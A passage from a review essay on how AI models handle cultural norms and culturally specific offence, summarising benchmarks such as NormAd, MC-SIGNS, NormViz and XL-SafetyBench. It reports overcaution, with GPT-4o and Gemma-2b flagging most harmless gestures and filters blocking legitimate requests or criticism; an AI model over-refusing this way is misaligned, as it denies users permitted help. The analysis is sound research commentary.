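Norms can differ between groups within a country. According to the Atlas, dietary restrictions in India depend on religion, so a single Indian norm about food will be wrong for many Indians. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas records only the dominant narrative in each country, and they call their dataset a proxy for measuring adaptability that does not prescribe standards. They propose letting users supply their own norms and values, or opt out of adaptation. That is sensible for a product, and NormAd's norm level already tests something close to it. But it doesn't solve the problem at the country level, where the model has to guess which Indians the question is about.

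Etiquette is also a small part of social life, and Rao and colleagues agree that researchers need to test other kinds of norm. Within etiquette, the models struggled most with gifts, where one rule requires an odd number of flowers but forbids 13. A more serious gap is that NormAd hardly tests cases in which a local norm conflicts with someone's rights and adapting might be wrong. This is because the team, as a reasonable precaution, told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid harmful acts of discrimination, even where they are "deeply rooted in some cultures".

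*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such cases by testing whether models can tell if a norm binds everyone or only one culture. GPT-4.1 classed 70% of the universal norms, which include the ban on torture, as specific to a culture. Six other models sorted at least 97% of all the norms correctly, yet gave harmful responses to 40–42% of statements that misrepresented whom a norm applied to. "Harmful" is defined broadly and includes agreeing with a statement that attributes a custom to the wrong country.

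The third objection is that one right answer per story hides disagreement. Some Egyptians presumably don't mind an empty plate. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied disagreement within countries using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It begins with a table of how closely each pair of respondents agrees across a set of questions. If people share one set of beliefs, a single factor explains most of that table. The share it explains is

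VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N),

where N is the number of respondents and the λs are the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much each factor explains, with the largest first. A higher VE means a stronger consensus.

They calculated VE for people in ten countries who had answered the World Values Survey, and for 60 sets of model answers per country (ten models with six prompts each). They also counted how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one.

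On religious values in ethnically mixed countries, the models matched the human consensus on every question, but their VE was 0.17 higher, meaning they agreed with each other more than people did. They would score perfectly on a test with one right answer per question, and the score would not show this exaggerated agreement. On science and technology, they again agreed more than people did, but matched the human answer on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness in less mixed countries, their VE was 0.31 lower, meaning they agreed less than people did.

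A weakness of the comparison is that differences between models and prompts are not the same as differences between citizens, and nobody had asked the models to answer as a variety of people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) avoids this by having models predict the answers of individual respondents. On one morally charged question, a version of the open model Tulu 3 predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 people, whatever their country, and GPT-4o's predictions did not vary either.

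Both studies concern survey questions about values, so they don't show how many of NormAd's labels are for stories that people in the same country disagree about. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in each country about the stories themselves and record what share object, much as the survey used by Eriksson and colleagues did for its 150 scenarios.

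## Offensive gestures and the argument for cultural safety

In the United States, people cross their fingers to wish someone luck. In parts of Vietnam, the same gesture can be deeply offensive, especially to women. A travel assistant that recommended it to a visitor there would cause offence even though its advice contained no insult, threat or sexual language.

In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested how AI systems handle offensive gestures. In NormAd, models judge what other people do, but a system that draws pictures or gives advice can cause offence itself. The team concluded that AI safety must account for culture.

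### The gestures and their raters

The team's dataset, MC-SIGNS, covers only 288 of the possible pairings of 25 gestures with 85 countries. Of these, 181 came from sources such as travel advice, workplace etiquette guides and anthropological studies, which mostly record where a gesture gives offence. The team added pairs for the United States and Canada, and asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest countries where gestures that offend Americans might be acceptable.

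About five people rated each pair as hateful (aimed at a particular group), offensive, rude or not offensive, or said they were unsure. The first three ratings all count as "generally offensive". A pair is offensive in the dataset if at least three raters found it generally offensive or at least one found it hateful.

This rule is cautious. Four of five raters called the OK sign inoffensive in the United States, for example, but the pair counts as offensive because the fifth called it hateful, since white supremacists have used it. The instructions were cautious too. Raters had to set aside their own reaction and consider whether the gesture might offend older people, women or minorities, or had ever caused offence. They came from the same region as the country in question but not always from the country itself, so someone from elsewhere in South-East Asia could rate a gesture for Vietnam.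 On average, two raters agreed 76% of the time.

### Missed offence and false alarms

A system can fail by missing offensive gestures, which lowers its recall, or by flagging harmless ones, which lowers its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged).

When given a picture of a gesture and the name of a country, GPT-4o caught 87% of offensive cases (its recall) but wrongly flagged 58% of harmless ones (a specificity of 42%). Over-flagging on this scale would be a serious problem in practice, where most gestures are presumably harmless. If 100 of 1,000 gestures were offensive, GPT-4o would at these rates flag 87 of them along with 522 harmless ones, and about six in seven warnings would be false.

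The team tested language models, vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) and text-to-image models (which generate images from text). For text-to-image models, recall is the share of offensive requests the system rejected.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Errors when the request gave only the US meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (text-to-image) | 10.7% | 93% or more | 84.1% |
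| Imagen 3 (text-to-image) | 47.7% | 70% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-2b (language) | 99% | 1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o (vision-language) | 87% | 42% | 82.8% |

Gemma-2b labeled nearly everything offensive, so its high recall doesn't show cultural knowledge. DALL-E 3's low recall is also hard to interpret, because it drew all 25 gestures, including the middle finger, when the prompt named no country. Its safety system seems to have allowed rude gestures in general, so the low recall may not reflect a lack of knowledge about particular countries.

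The researchers then added a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's community gathering in Vietnam. Although this context should have made the risk easier to see, it made little difference to language models, and DALL-E 3's rejection rate fell to 4.5%. The vision-language models that already over-flagged gestures did so more often, with recall rising from 70–87% to 80–94% and specificity falling from 30–42% to 15–33%. GPT-3.5 had made similarly poor use of context in the COBRA Frames tests.

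The last column of the table comes from a test of ten gestures that are harmless or friendly in the United States. The prompts described what each gesture means there without naming it. For example, DALL-E 3 was asked to draw someone wishing another person luck in Vietnam, and the team counted an error if the picture showed crossed fingers. GPT-4o had an easier task because it was shown the gesture and only had to answer whether a user could wish someone luck with it there. Across such questions, it wrongly answered yes in 82.8% of cases.

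GPT-4o labelled most offensive gestures offensive when asked about offence, yet approved most of them when asked about luck. It may have learned the local meaning but failed to apply it. But its low specificity suggests that it tended to answer "offensive" to one question and "yes" to the other, whatever the gesture. Because the right answer to the luck question was always no, the test can't distinguish a failure to apply the local meaning from a tendency to answer yes.

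### Do models default to American meanings?

Yerukola and colleagues report that all the types of model they tested have a US-centric bias. The drawings are the best evidence for this, because DALL-E 3 was free to choose any gesture and usually chose the American one. (Crossed fingers also mean luck in Britain, so the default may be broader than the United States.)

The evidence from direct questions is mixed. DALL-E 3 rejected 27–41% of the gestures that are offensive in the United States and only 8–16% of those that are offensive elsewhere, as the claim predicts. GPT-4o showed the reverse on gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive in another country, answering correctly 30% of the time for the United States and 86.7% of the time for the other country. Over-flagging could produce this result by itself. The right answer for these gestures is always "not offensive" for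 the United States and "offensive" for the other country, so a model that flags nearly everything will score higher for the other country. On gestures that are offensive in the United States but harmless in the other country, over-flagging would look like a US-centric bias.

The comparison also covers only 24 gestures, so the percentages are imprecise. But the cautious labelling rule probably doesn't explain the findings, since the team got similar results when they counted a pair as offensive only if all five raters objected.

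These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. In one pair, the images show a plate given as a present in Japan, decorated with four fish in one and three in the other. Four is offensive because the word sounds like the word for death, while three has no special meaning. Models had to label each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and scored only if they got both images in a pair right. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 25.3% of pairs correctly and GPT-5.2 22.7%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

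The best three models recognised respected customs more reliably than offensive behaviour. GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3% when it read a description instead of viewing the picture, which suggests that part of the difficulty was identifying the relevant visual details. Training on 64,000 artificial images with explanations raised a small open model's score from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini's.

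About 64% of the pairs contain no offensive image, so these low scores are less informative about offence than they seem. Those pairs contrast a meaningful custom with a neutral act, a distinction that may be as unclear to a model as NormAd's "neither" was. Models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and comparatively well on Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil, which doesn't suggest that they simply default to American norms.

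*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test that hides the cultural mistake inside an ordinary request. It has 100 such requests for each of ten countries, written in a local language. In a Turkish example, a user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye. The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of relevant answers in which the model explicitly recognised the problem.

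| Model | United States | India | Türkiye | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 63% | 64% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 58% | 54% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 63% | 52% | 64.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 4% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Average of ten models | 69.5% | 37.7% | 38.5% | 49.9% |

When the researchers asked about the same sensitivities in short, direct questions, the average rate was 83.2%. The models therefore often had the knowledge but failed to apply it during another task, a problem that better knowledge of etiquette alone would not fix.

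The gap between countries is large, but models may have missed the problem in India rather than applied American meanings there. Each country also appears in only one language, so some of India's low score may reflect the models' weaker Hindi. Because every request contains a cultural problem, the test can't measure how often a model would give a needless warning. Neither this test nor NormViz includes image generation, so they can't show whether current image generators still make DALL-E 3's mistakes.

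### The premises of the argument

*Mind the Gesture* argues that safety systems need cultural awareness because what counts as harmful depends on culture, safety work has focused on explicit threats such as violence and sexual content, and models default to US meanings.

There is good evidence that harm depends on culture, though the effect is modest. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight datasets in which people had rated content for safety or offensiveness, grouping the raters into cultural zones from the Inglehart–Welzel map. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. On average, zone explained about 5% of the remaining variation between raters.

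They also looked for items that only one cultural group would consider unsafe. For this they divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. The score for item i and group q is

S(i, q) = H(i, q) × Π [1 − H(i, r)],

where H(i, q) is the probability that most of group q would call the item unsafe, and the product runs over every other group r with enough raters. One item expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Starting from the assumption that every rate of objection is equally likely, these votes give H = 0.984 for the first group and 0.002 for the second. With just these two groups, S is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

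In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items scored above 0.5 for one group. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a team without raters from that group would wrongly label these items safe. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, the share falls to about 3%.

There is also evidence that safety work has neglected culture. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) reports that most safety tests for models that handle images focus on physical harm. OpenAI acknowledged that the design of GPT-4's safety measures was US-centric. Among 1,062 candidate records, Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety datasets that reported both their raters' demographics and geographical background.

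Work in more languages doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which Yerukola co-wrote, introduces a moderation tool for 17 languages. The tool reads a user's request and a model's reply, and reports whether each is harmful, which safety categories it violates and whether the model refused. On the team's own test of 29,000 examples, its F1 score for harmful requests was 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3, a similar tool from Meta. This is a large practical improvement for people who don't write in English.

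But most of the 1.91 million training examples are machine translations from English, as *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety in Polish, also points out. AI models labelled the English versions, and the team copied those labels to the translations. GPT-4o alone labelled the conversations that began in other languages. People checked 50 examples per language, and their verdicts on the originals and translations agreed almost perfectly. That is good evidence that the translations preserved the meaning, but not that the tool would recognise local taboos, which translated English examples are unlikely to contain. Results on other collections were uneven. PolyGuard's main version caught 84% of toxic texts in a Portuguese collection but only 46% of toxic tweets in a Thai one, although it was trained on both languages.

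*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews work in which small and medium-sized models that looked safe by standard toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators judged culturally insensitive or harmful.

The premise about US meanings is the weakest as stated, but the argument doesn't depend on it. It requires only that models detect offence less reliably for some countries than for others, and the results from India and Türkiye support that.

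### Offence, caution and prejudice

One objection is that giving offence is not a safety matter. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Pluralis v0.1*. Their benchmark for six Asia-Pacific countries rates safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Advising someone in a Chinese cultural setting to give a clock as a present is safe but inappropriate, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. Advising someone to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore is unsafe, because bringing one in is illegal. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* defines safety more broadly, to include respect for a culture's emotional, social and spiritual norms.

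Separate ratings seem better, because a single score could hide a dangerous failure among many small lapses of manners. Culture still matters to ordinary safety, however. About 27% of the pairs in MC-SIGNS involve rude behaviour, but others involve sexual harassment, antisemitism or homophobia. Raters compared the quenelle, an arm gesture, to a Nazi salute when made in France, while all five raters for South Korea found no meaning in it. A company that bans hateful images therefore needs cultural knowledge to apply that rule.

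Protecting the most sensitive reader could also lead to over-flagging. Yerukola and colleagues accept that some people in a country may not mind a gesture that their dataset labels offensive. They reply that they focus on inclusivity and safety, and that systems should prevent content that some groups experience as harmful or exclusionary.

Their own results show the drawback of this policy. The language models' prompts included instructions to consider historical, generational and minority perspectives, which probably encouraged flagging. But the raters had similar instructions and left many pairs unflagged that the models flagged, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. An assistant can mention that crossed fingers offend some people in Vietnam and let the user decide, which does little harm if the warning is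 unnecessary. But an image generator that blocks the request also stops someone illustrating a guide to Vietnamese etiquette.

The consequences are more serious for opinions. If the most sensitive group always decides what is unsafe, a filter would have to treat the attack on the Catholic Church as unsafe for everyone, and people could no longer criticise a powerful institution in those terms.

Following local norms, on the other hand, can entrench prejudice. In another item from the reanalysed datasets, the writer wishes Uganda well in "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but only one of five from secular countries that emphasise survival did. A system that followed the second group would allow it. The raters came from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, so their votes are not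 evidence of opinion in Uganda. Saakyan and colleagues do not oppose adaptation, but they warn that maps of cultural values can encourage essentialism, the belief that a culture has a fixed and uniform character, and that such data could contribute to stereotypes about individuals.

The labelling rule behind MC-SIGNS offers some protection against a majority dismissing an insult to a minority, because a single rating of "hateful" outweighs four raters who see no problem. But the rule can't reject a complaint that is itself prejudiced. If three of five raters objected to two men holding hands, the rule would label the men's behaviour offensive.

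Banerjee and colleagues want local communities to define harm and help reduce it. That would be better than copying labels from English, and they report that training on local people's preferences substantially reduced culturally harmful answers. But it doesn't settle who speaks for a community, which matters most to the minorities within it. A safer policy would let local norms add warnings but not remove protections against hatred. A model could then explain a local objection to the two men without endorsing it.
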